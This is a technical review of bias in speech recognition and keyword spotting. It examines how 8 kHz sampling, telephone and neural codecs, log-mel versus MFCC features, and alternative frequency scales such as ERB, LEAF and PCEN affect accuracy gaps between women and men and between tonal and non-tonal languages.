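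The small effect of swapping fricatives counts against the idea that a recogniser fails on women's *s* merely because it expects a man's. It does not rule out an effect of sample rate, because the swapped recordings still contained a complete *s* from one speaker or the other, while a recording sampled at 8 kHz lacks part of the sound. Repeating the experiment with everything above 4 kHz removed would be more informative.

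### Telephone and internet codecs

When people speak to a recogniser over a telephone or internet call, software called a codec compresses the voice before transmission. *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio* (Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic, 2025) tested whether this compression affects women's and men's voices equally. The study used 6,300 recordings from TIMIT, a collection of sentences read by 630 Americans from eight dialect regions.

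Altwlkany and colleagues passed each recording through five codecs. G.711 and G.729A are telephone codecs for 8 kHz audio. Opus is common in internet calls and can carry a wider range of frequencies. EnCodec and Descript are neural networks trained to compress sound. The researchers then compared each result with the original using ViSQOL, a program that estimates how good the sound would seem to a listener.

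Estimated quality was higher for men with every codec. The table gives the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Codec | Kilobits per second | Cohen's d in favour of men |
|---|---|---|
| G.711 (μ-law version) | 64 | 1.24 |
| G.711 (A-law version) | 64 | 1.18 |
| G.729A | 8 | 1.06 |
| Opus | 6 | 0.80 |
| Opus | 8 | 0.87 |
| Opus | 12 | 0.61 |
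| Opus | 24 | 0.23 |
| EnCodec | 3 | 0.08 |
| EnCodec | 6 | 0.18 |
| EnCodec | 12 | 0.32 |
| EnCodec | 24 | 0.37 |
| Descript | 8 | 0.30 |

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a value of 1.24 means a randomly chosen recording of a man scores higher than one of a woman about 81% of the time. For EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, the figure is 55%. The Descript result may be unreliable because Altwlkany and colleagues could not reproduce the codec's advertised bitrate.

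The speaker's dialect, age, race and education made no notable difference. Each explained less than 2% of the variation in quality with every codec, while gender explained 24.5% with the μ-law version of G.711.

Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that the rules built into telephone codecs suit the frequencies of men's voices. This is hard to believe for G.711, which has one of the largest gaps but contains no model of the human voice. It stores each sample of the sound separately, on a loudness scale that gives quiet sounds more precision. G.729A does use a voice model, yet its gap is smaller.

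The loss of high frequencies is a better explanation. G.711 cannot carry anything above 4 kHz, and ViSQOL compares its output with a recording that includes those frequencies. The Opus results also support this explanation. Opus usually carries only narrowband speech at its lowest bitrates and a wider range at higher ones, and the gender gap falls from 0.87 at 8 kilobits per second to 0.23 at 24. However, a higher bitrate also reduces other kinds of distortion, which could account for some of that fall. Passing the original recordings through a 4 kHz filter without any codec would test the explanation directly. If this produced a similar gap, the codec's rules could not be the main cause.

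Narrowband calls remain common. Infobip, where the three researchers work, handled about 4.3 billion calls with G.711 in the second half of 2024.

However, a large gap in estimated quality need not lead to a large gap in recognition errors. A listener may find a muffled voice unpleasant and still understand every word. A recogniser trained on narrowband speech learns to identify words without the missing frequencies, and it can often identify a blurred consonant from the rest of the sentence. Hutiri and colleagues trained keyword spotters on 8 kHz audio, which lacks the same frequencies as a G.711 call, yet the gap between women and men widened by only about one percentage point. The two studies used different speakers, so we cannot compare their results exactly, but a drop in estimated quality is a poor guide to the number of extra errors.

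### Speech recognition with missing frequencies

Speech recognisers make more errors on 8 kHz audio. In *Channel-Aware Pretraining of Joint Encoder-Decoder Self-Supervised Model for Telephonic-Speech ASR*, Sukhadia and Umesh (2022) trained and tested recognisers on the same LibriSpeech audiobooks at both sample rates. The recognisers had first learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled audiobooks, telephone calls or both. The table gives the WER on the easier of two test sets.

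| Unlabelled recordings | 16 kHz | 8 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 11.5% | 13.2% |
| Telephone calls | 12.9% | 14.2% |
| Both | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Both, with separate sound categories for each source | 7.6% | 8.3% |

Sukhadia and Umesh found that lowering the sample rate increased errors by between 9% and 15%, but they did not report separate results for women and men. In the best recogniser, overall WER rose by 0.7 points. If women and men each spoke half of the words and men's WER did not fall, the gap could have widened by at most 1.4 points.

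*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test by gender. It tested recognisers on 114 kinds of difficult audio, including recordings resampled to half their original rate and recordings with everything above 4 kHz removed. It measured the gender gap as the logarithm of the ratio between women's and men's WER. But it averaged the results for these two changes with those for much more severe filtering, removal of low frequencies, and changes in volume, so the published gender results can't show how the gap changes when a recording loses only its highest frequencies.

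The combined results do not consistently favour one gender either. On average across models, WER was higher for women on LibriSpeech and Spanish audiobooks, and higher for men on TED talks, Common Voice and recorded meetings. The test sets were small, with 20 women and 20 men in LibriSpeech and six women and ten men in the TED talks. A ratio measured on damaged audio includes any gap that already existed in the clean recordings, so finding the effect of the damage requires comparing the ratio before and after.

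Shah and colleagues have released their altered LibriSpeech recordings and code, so another team could compare women's and men's errors at 4 kHz without making new recordings. However, 40 speakers would be too few to detect a small effect.

Liu, Vunderink and colleagues (2024), in *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?*, studied much lower sample rates to find out when speech becomes too unclear to reveal private conversations. Whisper made no errors on clean read speech sampled at 20,000 Hz but got more than 97% of the words wrong at 800 Hz and below. Six listeners tried to transcribe recordings that software had attempted to restore from rates of 800 to 2,000 Hz, and did slightly worse than Whisper. All the clean recordings came from one woman, so the study cannot be used to compare women with men.

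### Noise, echo and gaps in the sound

Results for other kinds of audio damage are easier to find, but most kinds are poor substitutes for a lower sample rate. Noise, for example, can cover every frequency, while a lower sample rate leaves frequencies below 4 kHz untouched. Monir and colleagues also found, using noisy recordings, that poor audio doesn't always put women at a disadvantage.

Shah and colleagues also tested adversarial noise, which an attacker designs to make a recogniser fail. On LibriSpeech, it raised Whisper's error rate much more for women than for men. They found this surprising because the noise does not target particular frequencies. The gap can evidently widen for reasons unrelated to high-frequency consonants.

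Ginjala and colleagues tested their nine recognisers with noise, echo, added silence and missing stretches of sound. They left out filtering, saying that Shah and colleagues had already studied it, and converted all audio to 16 kHz. They report gender gaps only for clean recordings. Neither benchmark therefore shows whether 8 kHz audio widens the gap between women and men.

Their results by ethnicity do show that a ratio can mislead when audio is badly damaged. After they silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the max-min ratio between ethnic groups fell for every recogniser, to between 36% and 79% of its original value. But recognition got much worse overall. For example, the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 4.7% to 33.9%.

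Milder damage had less consistent effects. With strong echo, the ethnic ratio grew by 9% to 13% for four of the recognisers. With noise as loud as the speech, it shrank for most of them but grew by 12% for Granite-Speech-8B. Lowering the sample rate to 8 kHz is closer to mild damage than to silencing a third of a recording, so there is little reason to expect it to shrink the ratio as silencing did.

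### Accents and languages

No published test appears to compare accents at 8 kHz and 16 kHz. Hutiri and colleagues compared only women and men. Ginjala and colleagues tested accents with noise and silence but not with missing frequencies. Shah and colleagues included 640 recordings of accented English, about a quarter of them South Asian and a quarter British, but did not lower the recordings' sample rate.

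The codec results for American dialects are reassuring about sound quality but provide little evidence about recognition. American dialects differ largely in their vowels, and an 8 kHz recording keeps the frequencies that matter most for vowels. A lower sample rate could matter more for accents that differ in their high-frequency consonants. In northern and central Spain, for example, most speakers pronounce *casa* ("house") with an *s* and *caza* ("hunt") with the *th* of "think", while most Latin Americans pronounce the two words identically. The difference between *s* and *th* is harder to detect at 8 kHz, so a recogniser might lose an advantage it had with the speakers from Spain. The accuracy gap between the two groups could then narrow without recognition improving for Latin Americans.

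A fair test would take the same recordings of each accent, reduce one copy to 8 kHz, and train and test a separate recogniser at each rate. Comparing real telephone calls with studio recordings would not answer the question. Sukhadia and Umesh describe labelled telephone speech as scarce, so a telephone recogniser may have had fewer accents in its training data.

There is slightly more evidence about languages, but it has similar problems. Altwlkany and colleagues also ran their codec test on about 170,000 recordings in 17 languages from VoxForge, a public collection. Recordings in Romance languages such as Spanish and French had higher estimated quality than those in Germanic languages such as Dutch and German. The difference was small for G.711 (Cohen's d of 0.13) and larger for EnCodec (0.32 to 0.35).

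VoxForge does not record the speakers' gender, and the gender gap for G.711 was large. If women's share of the recordings were 11 percentage points higher in the Germanic group than in the Romance group, that alone could produce a difference of about 0.13 between the groups for G.711. The same imbalance would explain only a small part of the difference for EnCodec, whose gender gap is much smaller. Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that EnCodec's training data did not represent all languages well. Differences in microphones between the language collections could also contribute.

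Shah and colleagues found that Whisper large-v2 had a lower WER in Spanish than in English on clean recordings, 5.8% against 8.0%, but lost more accuracy in Spanish under every kind of simulated noise, echo and audio processing. This suggests that a language with fewer errors on clean audio can lose more accuracy when the audio gets worse. However, the Spanish and English recordings came from different collections, and the results again combine missing frequencies with other changes.

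## Does the choice between log-mel and MFCC features change who is served worse?

The choice can change which group is served worse, but not in a predictable direction. In one set of English recordings, small keyword spotters recognised women more accurately than men with log-mel features, and men more accurately than women with MFCC. In four other datasets, the same group was recognised more accurately with both kinds of feature, and only the size of the gap changed. Feature settings affect overall accuracy much more consistently than they affect the gap.

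### The pilot on Google Speech Commands

Toussaint and colleagues made the first comparison in their 2021 pilot. They used the same two networks and feature settings as the later, larger experiment, but only one dataset, Google Speech Commands. Their fairness measure is nearly the same as reliability bias, but it compares each group's score with the average of the group scores instead of the overall score.

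They tested the effect of each setting separately with a linear regression. The table gives the options that did significantly better at 16 kHz.

| Setting | Larger network, accuracy | Larger network, narrower gap | Low-latency CNN, accuracy | Low-latency CNN, narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature type | No clear difference | Log-mel | MFCC | MFCC |
| Mel bands | Fewer | Fewer | Mixed | Fewer |
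| Frame length | No clear difference | Longer | Shorter than 40 ms | No clear difference |
| Frame step | Shorter | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Window curve | No clear difference | Hamming | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The effects on the gap are small. In a regression with one predictor, the published F statistic gives the share of variation that the predictor explains:

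$$R^2=\frac{F}{F+1{,}726}$$

Feature type explains 2.4% of the variation in the accuracy gap between speaker groups for the larger network (F = 43.2) and 0.7% for the low-latency CNN (F = 12.0), but it explains 18.5% of the variation in the low-latency CNN's accuracy.

The result for the low-latency CNN may be weaker than it looks. The 1,726 in the formula implies 1,728 models per network, twice the 864 possible combinations of settings. Toussaint and colleagues may have trained each combination twice, but if they instead counted each model twice, the F of 12.0 should be about 6.0, below their threshold for significance.

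At 8 kHz, log-mel features gave both networks a narrower gap between speaker groups than MFCC features did, but lower accuracy. For the low-latency CNN, the fairer feature therefore changed with the sample rate, even though the speakers and words were the same.

All of these results could be explained if switching from log-mel to MFCC raises accuracy for men relative to women in these recordings. MFCC would then widen the gap for the larger network, which tends to do better on men, and narrow it at 16 kHz for the low-latency CNN, which tends to do better on women. Lowering the sample rate also seems to favour men. If it removed most of the women's lead with the low-latency CNN, switching to MFCC would put men ahead and widen the gap. This explanation is an inference, because Toussaint and colleagues reported the size of each gap but not its direction, though the later experiment supports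 it.

### The same comparison in five datasets

Hutiri and colleagues looked most closely at the low-latency CNN at 8 kHz, where they expected the choice of features to matter most. The last column of the table follows from the others. For example, if the model performs better for men and the gap is wider with MFCC than with log-mel, then MFCC favours men more than log-mel does.

| Dataset | Ahead with log-mel | Ahead with MFCC | Narrower median gap | MFCC shifts the balance towards |
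|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech Commands | Women | Men | Log-mel | Men |
| Common Voice, English | Men | Men | Log-mel | Men |
| Common Voice, German | Men | Men | MFCC | Women |
| Common Voice, French | Men | Men | MFCC | Women |
| Common Voice, Kinyarwanda | Women | Women | Log-mel | Women |

MFCC shifted the balance towards men in both English datasets and towards women in the other three. This might be related to the English language or the English keywords, but the pattern is weak evidence for any explanation, because a two-to-three split would occur five times in eight if the direction were random.

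The measure may account for part of the result. Reliability bias is based on a ratio, so the same 0.03 difference between groups counts for more when scores are lower. Scores of 0.80 and 0.77 give a bias of 0.038, while 0.70 and 0.67 give 0.044. Log-mel lowered accuracy in these models, which would make MFCC look fairer. That could explain some of the German and French results, but not the English and Kinyarwanda ones, where log-mel gave a narrower gap despite the lower scores.

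The reversal in Google Speech Commands needs extra caution because crowd workers assigned the dataset's gender labels. Hutiri's doctoral thesis, *Design Patterns for Detecting and Mitigating Bias in Edge AI* (2023), which includes the same experiment, notes that cultural background affects such judgements and that the researchers could not match the workers' backgrounds to the speakers'. Wrong labels alone could not produce a reversal, since both feature types used the same labels, but the reversal may partly reflect differences between high and low voices instead of gender.

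How much does the choice matter on average? In their analysis of variance, Hutiri and colleagues list no significant overall effect of the MFCC setting on reliability bias. (This setting includes the option of using log-mel directly.) They do list a significant effect for the combination of dataset, network and MFCC setting, with a sum of squares of 0.966. One sixth of the models used log-mel. If the effect comes entirely from the difference $D$ between log-mel and MFCC, then

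$$0.966=17{,}280\times\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{5}{6}\times D^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad D\approx 0.020$$

Switching features would therefore typically change the gap by about two percentage points, roughly twice the average effect of the sample rate. The gap grows for some combinations of dataset and network and shrinks for others, so the changes largely cancel out in the overall average.

By the same calculation, average accuracy, measured by MCC, is about 0.085 higher with MFCC. In the four Common Voice datasets, MFCC made the low-latency CNN at 8 kHz more accurate for both women and men. Choosing log-mel for the English recordings would narrow the gap, but the model would be less accurate for women than with MFCC.

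### Bands, coefficients and frames

With log-mel features, accuracy fell rapidly in both networks as the number of mel bands rose from 20 to 80, while the number of bands made little difference with MFCC. The average advantage of MFCC therefore comes partly from including log-mel models with many bands. On Google Speech Commands, the best log-mel models were about as accurate as the best MFCC models, even with the low-latency CNN at 8 kHz. The most accurate version of the larger network in the pilot used 20 log-mel bands.

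Other networks may handle many bands better. Toussaint and colleagues list seven earlier keyword-spotting studies, two of which used 80 log-mel bands. But most of the small networks that Bartoli and colleagues tested also scored higher with fewer bands when given enough frames.

The effect of the number of log-mel bands on the gap depended on the dataset:

- In English and French, more bands narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy.
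- In Kinyarwanda, fewer bands narrowed the gap and raised accuracy.
- In German and Google Speech Commands, there was no clear trend.

The pilot had linked fewer bands to a narrower gap on Google Speech Commands. The two findings are compatible, because the number of bands explained only 2.6% of the variation in the gap for the larger network and 0.8% for the low-latency CNN, which would be hard to see in a plot.

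The number of MFCC coefficients mattered even less. For the low-latency CNN at 8 kHz, 10 or 11 coefficients tended to give slightly higher accuracy than 12 to 14, and the choice had a negligible effect on the accuracy gap between speaker groups. Reducing the number from 14 to 10 also removes 29% of the network's inputs.

Frame settings had little effect on accuracy. In the larger experiment, only the frame step made a significant difference, and it explained less than 0.1% of the variation. Hutiri and colleagues list no significant effect of frame length, frame step or window on the accuracy gap between speaker groups.

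In the pilot, longer frames did go with a narrower gap for the larger network at both sample rates, but for the low-latency CNN at 8 kHz, shorter frames gave the narrower gap. The Hamming window had an advantage only for the larger network at 16 kHz. A real effect would be surprising because the alternative, the Hann window, has almost the same shape. The Hann window falls to zero at the ends of each frame, and the Hamming window falls to 8% of its peak.

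Comparisons between individual models can also be misleading. Two low-latency models in the pilot had the same frame length, number of bands and number of coefficients. The one with a 10-millisecond frame step had an MCC score of 0.804, and the one with a 12-millisecond step scored 0.762. They may also have used different windows, but neither frame step nor window had a significant effect on accuracy for this network, so most of the difference probably came from chance in training.

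### Three possible explanations

None of these studies tested why the features have these effects. Some arithmetic can show which explanations are plausible.

Mel bands can be too narrow for the resolution of the Fourier transform. With 8 kHz audio and a 256-point transform, the power values are 8,000/256 = 31.25 Hz apart. If the front end uses 80 mel bands, their centres are 2,146/81 = 26.5 mels apart, which is only about 17 Hz at the bottom of the range.

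The lowest band therefore runs from 0 to 34 Hz and picks up only the value at 31.25 Hz, which gets a weight of about 0.14 because it is so close to the edge of the triangle. The next band uses the same value with a weight of 0.86. After the logarithm, the two bands differ only by a constant, so one of them adds no information. Roughly 15 of the 80 bands depend on a single power value. With a 200-point transform, the values are 40 Hz apart and the lowest band contains no usable value. With 20 bands instead of 80, the lowest band is about 139 Hz wide and contains four values from the 256-point transform.

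Narrow bands could hurt log-mel more than MFCC, because each MFCC coefficient combines all the bands. But redundant inputs may do little harm, and most of the 80 bands contain several values, so narrow bands probably explain only part of the loss of accuracy.

Bands centred below the speaker's pitch, where there is little speech to measure, do not explain the gap either. Of the 80 bands, six are centred below the pitch of a 115 Hz voice and eleven below that of a 208 Hz voice. If these bands caused many errors, using more bands should put women further behind, but it narrowed the gap in English and French.

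**Traces of pitch.** A speaker's harmonics create a ripple across the mel bands, and MFCC can remove it by dropping the higher coefficients. The coefficient $c_n$ measures a wave with $n/2$ cycles across the whole range, so at 8 kHz each cycle covers about 4,292/n mels. A voice at 208 Hz has its next harmonic at 416 Hz, 232 mels higher. This spacing matches a coefficient of about

$$n=\frac{4{,}292}{232}\approx 18$$

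For a voice at 115 Hz, the spacing is 149 mels and the matching coefficient is about 29. Keeping only 10 to 14 coefficients should therefore remove most of the pitch ripple for both voices. This fits the accuracy results, where switching from log-mel to MFCC mattered far more than the exact number of coefficients.

It does not explain why removing pitch would narrow the gap in German and French but widen it in English and Kinyarwanda. Attanasio and colleagues also found that pitch differences between women and men rarely accompanied gaps in speech recognition accuracy.

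A small network may learn more easily from fewer inputs. This would explain why accuracy falls as log-mel bands increase, and why the number of bands hardly matters with MFCC, where the number of coefficients stays the same. With 98 frames, 80 log-mel bands produce 7,840 inputs, 20 bands produce 1,960, and 10 MFCC coefficients produce 980. This is the simplest explanation for the accuracy results, but it doesn't explain why women or men would benefit more.

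Researchers could compare 20 log-mel features with the 20 MFCCs computed from them. If no coefficients are dropped, the cosine transform is reversible, so both sets have the same size and contain the same information. Any remaining advantage for MFCCs would have to come from how the information is arranged.

### Evidence from other voice tasks

*Exploring Dynamic Parameters for Vietnamese Gender-Independent ASR* (2025) supports the idea that coarser features can help across genders. It compares speech recognisers using 6 and 13 MFCCs, trained on men, women or both. When the training data contained only one gender, the gap between genders was smaller with 6 coefficients. The suggested reason is that finer features capture details specific to the gender in the training data. Adding features that describe how the sound changes over time reduced errors further, and 6 MFCCs with these features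 beat 13 MFCCs on the gender missing from training. However, most developers have recordings of both women and men, and Hutiri and colleagues found that the choice between 10 and 14 coefficients had little effect with balanced training.

The favoured gender also changed with the input in a study of depression detection. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, trained networks on interviews, using either 40 mel bands or the raw waveform. They then repeated the training with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed women and men. These are the F1 scores for their simplest pair of models:

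| Input | Training data | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel bands | Original | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mel bands | Balanced | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Raw waveform | Original | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Raw waveform | Balanced | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Bailey and Plumbley suggest that mel bands emphasise pitch or vocal tract information, which the network can use to infer gender. In the original training data, 39% of the women and 22% of the men had depression, so gender helped predict depression. In keyword spotting with balanced recordings, a speaker's gender doesn't help predict which word they are saying.

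The scores also come from a validation set of 35 interviews, only five of them with depressed men. Another version of the raw-waveform model did better on women before balancing (0.68, against 0.55 for men) and better on men afterwards (0.67, against 0.59 for women). The choice of input may matter, but these results are not enough to tell which input is fairer.

There is more data on detecting artificially generated speech. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) gave the same type of classifier either a log spectrogram, which resembles log-mel without the mel scale, or features from WavLM, a network that had learned general patterns from 94,000 hours of speech. They trained a separate detector for each of 32 methods of generating fake speech. When they trained only on women's recordings, the average gap in equal error rate was 0.64 percentage points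 for the log spectrogram and 1.92 for WavLM. When they trained on both genders, it was 0.06 and 0.27.

Fursule and colleagues conclude that balanced data nearly removes the gap for the log spectrogram but leaves it largely intact for WavLM. But their figures show similar relative improvements of 90% for the log spectrogram and 86% for WavLM. With balanced data, men's average error rate was 1.6 times women's when using the log spectrogram and almost the same as women's when using WavLM.

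The features' effect on how much balanced data helped was much clearer when the detectors were tested on speech generated by methods not in their training data. Balancing reduced the gap from 0.94 to 0.21 points for the log spectrogram, but only from 1.59 to 1.49 for WavLM. Error rates were above 30% for both, so neither detector would be much use in practice.

Speaker verification, which checks a person's identity by voice, offers less direct evidence. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, cite earlier work in which separate feature sets for women and men reduced bias. They also tested two ready-made models, but the smaller one had both fewer inputs and less than a fifth of the parameters, so any difference in the models' gaps between speaker groups could come from network size instead of the features.

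### Which advice transfers to a new dataset?

Hutiri and colleagues recommend MFCC features with 20 or 32 mel bands, 10 or 11 coefficients and a Hamming window. They leave the frame length and step open, so 48 of the 864 combinations remain to be tried for each network and sample rate.

The advice to use few mel bands is the most likely to transfer, at least for similar convolutional networks. With log-mel features, using fewer bands improved accuracy on all five datasets, and with MFCC features it reduced computation with almost no loss of accuracy. Using 10 or 11 MFCC coefficients is also a sensible default.

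MFCCs are a good starting point for a very small network. For a larger one, log-mel features with about 20 bands are also worth trying, since they were at least as accurate as MFCCs on Google Speech Commands at 16 kHz.

Log-mel is safer if the device might record at a different sample rate from the training data. When Toussaint and colleagues tested low-latency models on audio with the wrong sample rate, the best MCC with MFCC fell from 0.804 to 0.25, while log-mel models degraded less. *Enhancement of a Text-Independent Speaker Verification System by using Feature Combination* (2024) also describes sensitivity to differences between training and test conditions as the main weakness of MFCC. A likely reason is that a different sample rate moves each sound to different mel bands. A convolutional network can tolerate some movement, but MFCC's cosine transform spreads the change across all the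 coefficients.

Whether log-mel or MFCC features were fairer depended on the dataset, and in the pilot it also depended on the network and the sample rate, even with the same recordings. Advice about which to choose therefore doesn't transfer reliably, and a developer has to measure the accuracy of both for each group, using speakers like the product's users. Measurement is even more necessary for accents, because none of these keyword-spotting experiments compared the two feature types across accent groups.

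## Would other frequency scales or learned features treat language and speaker groups more equally?

A different frequency scale might help speakers of tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes words, but the evidence is weak. One study found a much smaller gap between tonal and non-tonal languages with several alternatives to the mel scale. However, its results do not fit its explanation, and current recognisers that use mel features transcribe Mandarin very accurately. Features learned from unlabelled speech have not removed the gaps between groups of English speakers.

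### The case against the mel scale

In Mandarin, the syllable "ma" can mean "mother", "horse" or "scold", depending on whether the pitch stays level, dips or falls. More than 60% of the world's languages use tone to some degree, according to an estimate cited in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* (Shen, Watkins and colleagues, 2024).

Chauhan and Pundhir (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations*, argue that the mel scale puts speakers of tonal languages at a disadvantage. They say the important pitch movements fall between 200 and 500 Hz, where they estimate that a system needs a resolution of 3 to 5 Hz. They estimate that 40 mel bands give an average resolution of about 77 Hz, some 22 times too coarse. They conclude that systems based on the mel scale cannot represent tonal distinctions, because all frequencies within a band become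 indistinguishable.

To test this, they trained recognisers on Common Voice recordings in five tonal languages (Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese, Thai and Punjabi) and six non-tonal ones (English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Dutch). Each recogniser had the same design and 5 million parameters, and only the front end changed. Apart from standard mel features, they tried six front ends:

- ERB (equivalent rectangular bandwidth) and Bark filters follow estimates of how finely the ear itself separates frequencies.
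- The constant-Q transform (CQT) spaces its bands a musical semitone apart.
- SincNet and LEAF adjust their filters during training. SincNet learns the lower and upper limit of each band, and LEAF learns the centre and width.
- Per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN) keeps the mel bands but replaces the logarithm.

PCEN divides the power $E_t$ in each band by a running average $M_t$ of its recent power, which evens out differences in loudness and steady background noise:

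$$M_t=(1-s)\,M_{t-1}+s\,E_t\qquad\qquad \text{PCEN}_t=\left(\frac{E_t}{(\epsilon+M_t)^{\alpha}}+\delta\right)^{r}-\delta^{r}$$

The constants $s$, $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $r$ set how quickly the average updates and how strong the compression is, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The table shows the results. The spacing column is calculated for filters covering 0 to 8,000 Hz and assumes that LEAF and SincNet start with mel spacing, as they usually do.

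| Front end | Filters | Spacing near 300 Hz | Error, tonal | Error, non-tonal | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 40 | 61–66 Hz | 31.2% | 18.7% | 12.5 |
| ERB | 32 | 58 Hz | 26.4% | 17.8% | 8.6 |
| Bark | 24 | 90–100 Hz | 27.2% | 18.1% | 9.1 |
| CQT | 84 | 18 Hz | 28.8% | 19.2% | 9.6 |
| LEAF | 64 | 39 Hz before training | 25.8% | 17.5% | 8.3 |
| SincNet | 64 | 39 Hz before training | 30.8% | 18.5% | 12.3 |
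| Mel with PCEN | 40 | 61–66 Hz | 28.9% | 18.2% | 10.7 |

### Problems with the comparison

Chauhan and Pundhir counted wrong characters for the tonal languages and wrong words for the others, so the 12.5-point gap is not a meaningful measure of how much worse the recognisers did on tonal languages. Scoring every language by word would probably have widened the gap, because character error rates are usually lower than word error rates.

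The amount of training data may also differ between languages. Chauhan and Pundhir used 2,000 test recordings per language "to eliminate dataset size effects", but this does not correct for differences in training data. They do not report the hours of training speech per language, and Common Voice contains far more English, German and French than Vietnamese or Punjabi.

These problems matter less when comparing front ends within one language, because the unit and the training data stay the same. Replacing mel with LEAF reduced errors by 19% to 24% in the tonal languages and by 5% to 7% in the non-tonal ones. This is the best evidence that the front end matters more for tonal languages.

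Chauhan and Pundhir also report that LEAF's benefit grows with the number of tones, with a correlation of 0.88 across the five tonal languages. However, the benefit correlates almost as strongly with the original error rate, at 0.86. Five languages are too few to tell whether LEAF helps more where there are more tones or where there are more errors to remove.

Some of the figures need checking. The results for individual languages average to a gap of 13.2 points with mel and 7.4 with LEAF, not the reported 12.5 and 8.3. The English error rate of 15.2% is also surprisingly low for such a small network. In the benchmark by Ginjala and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of about 25% on a later release of Common Voice, although it had probably not been trained on Common Voice recordings.

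### Does finer resolution explain the improvement?

The ERB filters hardly improve the resolution in the range that Chauhan and Pundhir consider crucial. The distance between neighbouring filters at frequency $f$ is roughly

$$\Delta f_{\text{mel}}=\frac{700+f}{1127}\times\frac{2840}{41}\qquad\qquad \Delta f_{\text{ERB}}=24.7\,(1+0.00437f)\times\frac{33.3}{33}$$

At 300 Hz, this gives 61 Hz for 40 mel filters and 58 Hz for 32 ERB filters. (Chauhan and Pundhir give 66 Hz for mel.) About 4.7 mel filters or 4.9 ERB filters fit between 200 and 500 Hz. A difference this small hardly explains a drop in error from 31.2% to 26.4%.

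ERB has a clearer advantage at lower pitches. At 100 Hz, within the range of many men's voices, its filters are 36 Hz apart, compared with 49 Hz for mel. But above about 380 Hz, the ERB filters are further apart than the mel filters.

The other front ends fit the explanation even less well. Bark filters are much coarser than mel filters, yet they reduced the error for tonal languages to 27.2%. PCEN reduced it to 28.9% without changing the filters. The CQT has by far the finest spacing but did worse than ERB and Bark.

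LEAF seems to support the argument better. Chauhan and Pundhir report that 42% of its filters were between 80 and 500 Hz after training on tonal languages, which would put them about 16 Hz apart. They report 23% for mel, but with their settings only 7 of the 40 mel filters, or 17.5%, are centred in that range.

Such a large shift in LEAF's filters would be unusual. *EfficientLEAF* (2022) explains that LEAF starts as an approximate mel spectrogram. *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) compared the filters before and after training on three tasks and found that they had hardly moved. Only LEAF's PCEN stage seemed to have learned anything. *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* (2023) started the filters from four different arrangements, including mel, Bark and random spacing, and found that they tended to stay close to where they began. Tonal speech might move them further,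 but the test needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

LEAF's advantage could have causes other than learning. Adding PCEN to ordinary mel features gave a 2.3-point improvement, compared with 5.4 points for LEAF. LEAF also had 64 filters, and 64 mel filters would be only 39 Hz apart even without learning. Chauhan and Pundhir did not test 64 mel filters, so their results cannot separate the benefit of learning from that of having more filters.

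Their estimate of the necessary resolution also seems to confuse two abilities. Separating two steady tones that are 3 to 5 Hz apart takes a frame of roughly

$$\frac{1}{5\text{ Hz}}=200\text{ ms}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{1}{3\text{ Hz}}\approx 333\text{ ms}$$

which is at least as long as a typical syllable. The 25-millisecond frames in this experiment limit the resolution to about 40 Hz, whatever filters follow. A recogniser of tones has an easier task, because it only needs to notice that one voice has moved up or down.

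Overlapping filters can register a movement much smaller than the distance between them. Suppose a single harmonic lies halfway between two mel filters near 300 Hz and rises by 3 Hz. It moves by about 5% of the spacing, so the filters' weights change from 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.45 and 0.55. The difference in power between the two bands changes by

$$10\log_{10}\frac{0.549}{0.451}\approx 0.85\text{ decibels}$$

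Noise could hide such a small change, but tones often move by tens of hertz. Higher harmonics also move further than the pitch. When a 200 Hz voice rises by 3 Hz, its fifth harmonic rises by 15 Hz.

In one test, Chauhan and Pundhir found that replacing mel features helped with tones much more than with vowels. The test measured how well the features distinguish pairs of sounds, a task in which guessing gives 50%. Accuracy for tones rose from 71.2% with mel to 82.4% with ERB and 83.7% with LEAF, while accuracy for vowels rose by less than two points. The small change in filter spacing does not explain the gain for tones, so the cause remains unclear.

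Some front ends may have lower error rates simply because they are easier to learn from. ERB and Bark give the network fewer inputs, and PCEN removes differences in loudness. Hutiri and colleagues also found that small networks did better with fewer log-mel bands. If the tonal languages had less training data, anything that makes learning easier would probably help them more than the other languages. Researchers could test this by giving every front end 40 filters and every language the same number of training hours and speakers.

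### Mel features and Mandarin

Experiments on Mandarin show that mel features carry information about tone. In *Mandarin Tone Classification Without Pitch Tracking*, Ryant, Yuan and Liberman (2014) trained a neural network to identify the tones of syllables in news broadcasts. It misclassified 15.6% of the syllables when given 40 MFCCs per frame, compared with 22.7% when given measured pitch and loudness instead.

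Shen and colleagues point out that such a classifier might rely on some syllables occurring more often with certain tones. But a change of tone also affects voice quality and the balance between low and high frequencies. *Inferring Pitch from Coarse Spectral Features* (2022) argues that a model can use these changes even when it cannot distinguish individual harmonics.

The number of coefficients may matter. Ryant and colleagues used 40 MFCCs, but many small keyword spotters keep only 10 to 14, which removes much of the ripple caused by pitch. In a tonal language, losing this ripple could make it harder to distinguish a wake word from a phrase that differs only in tone.

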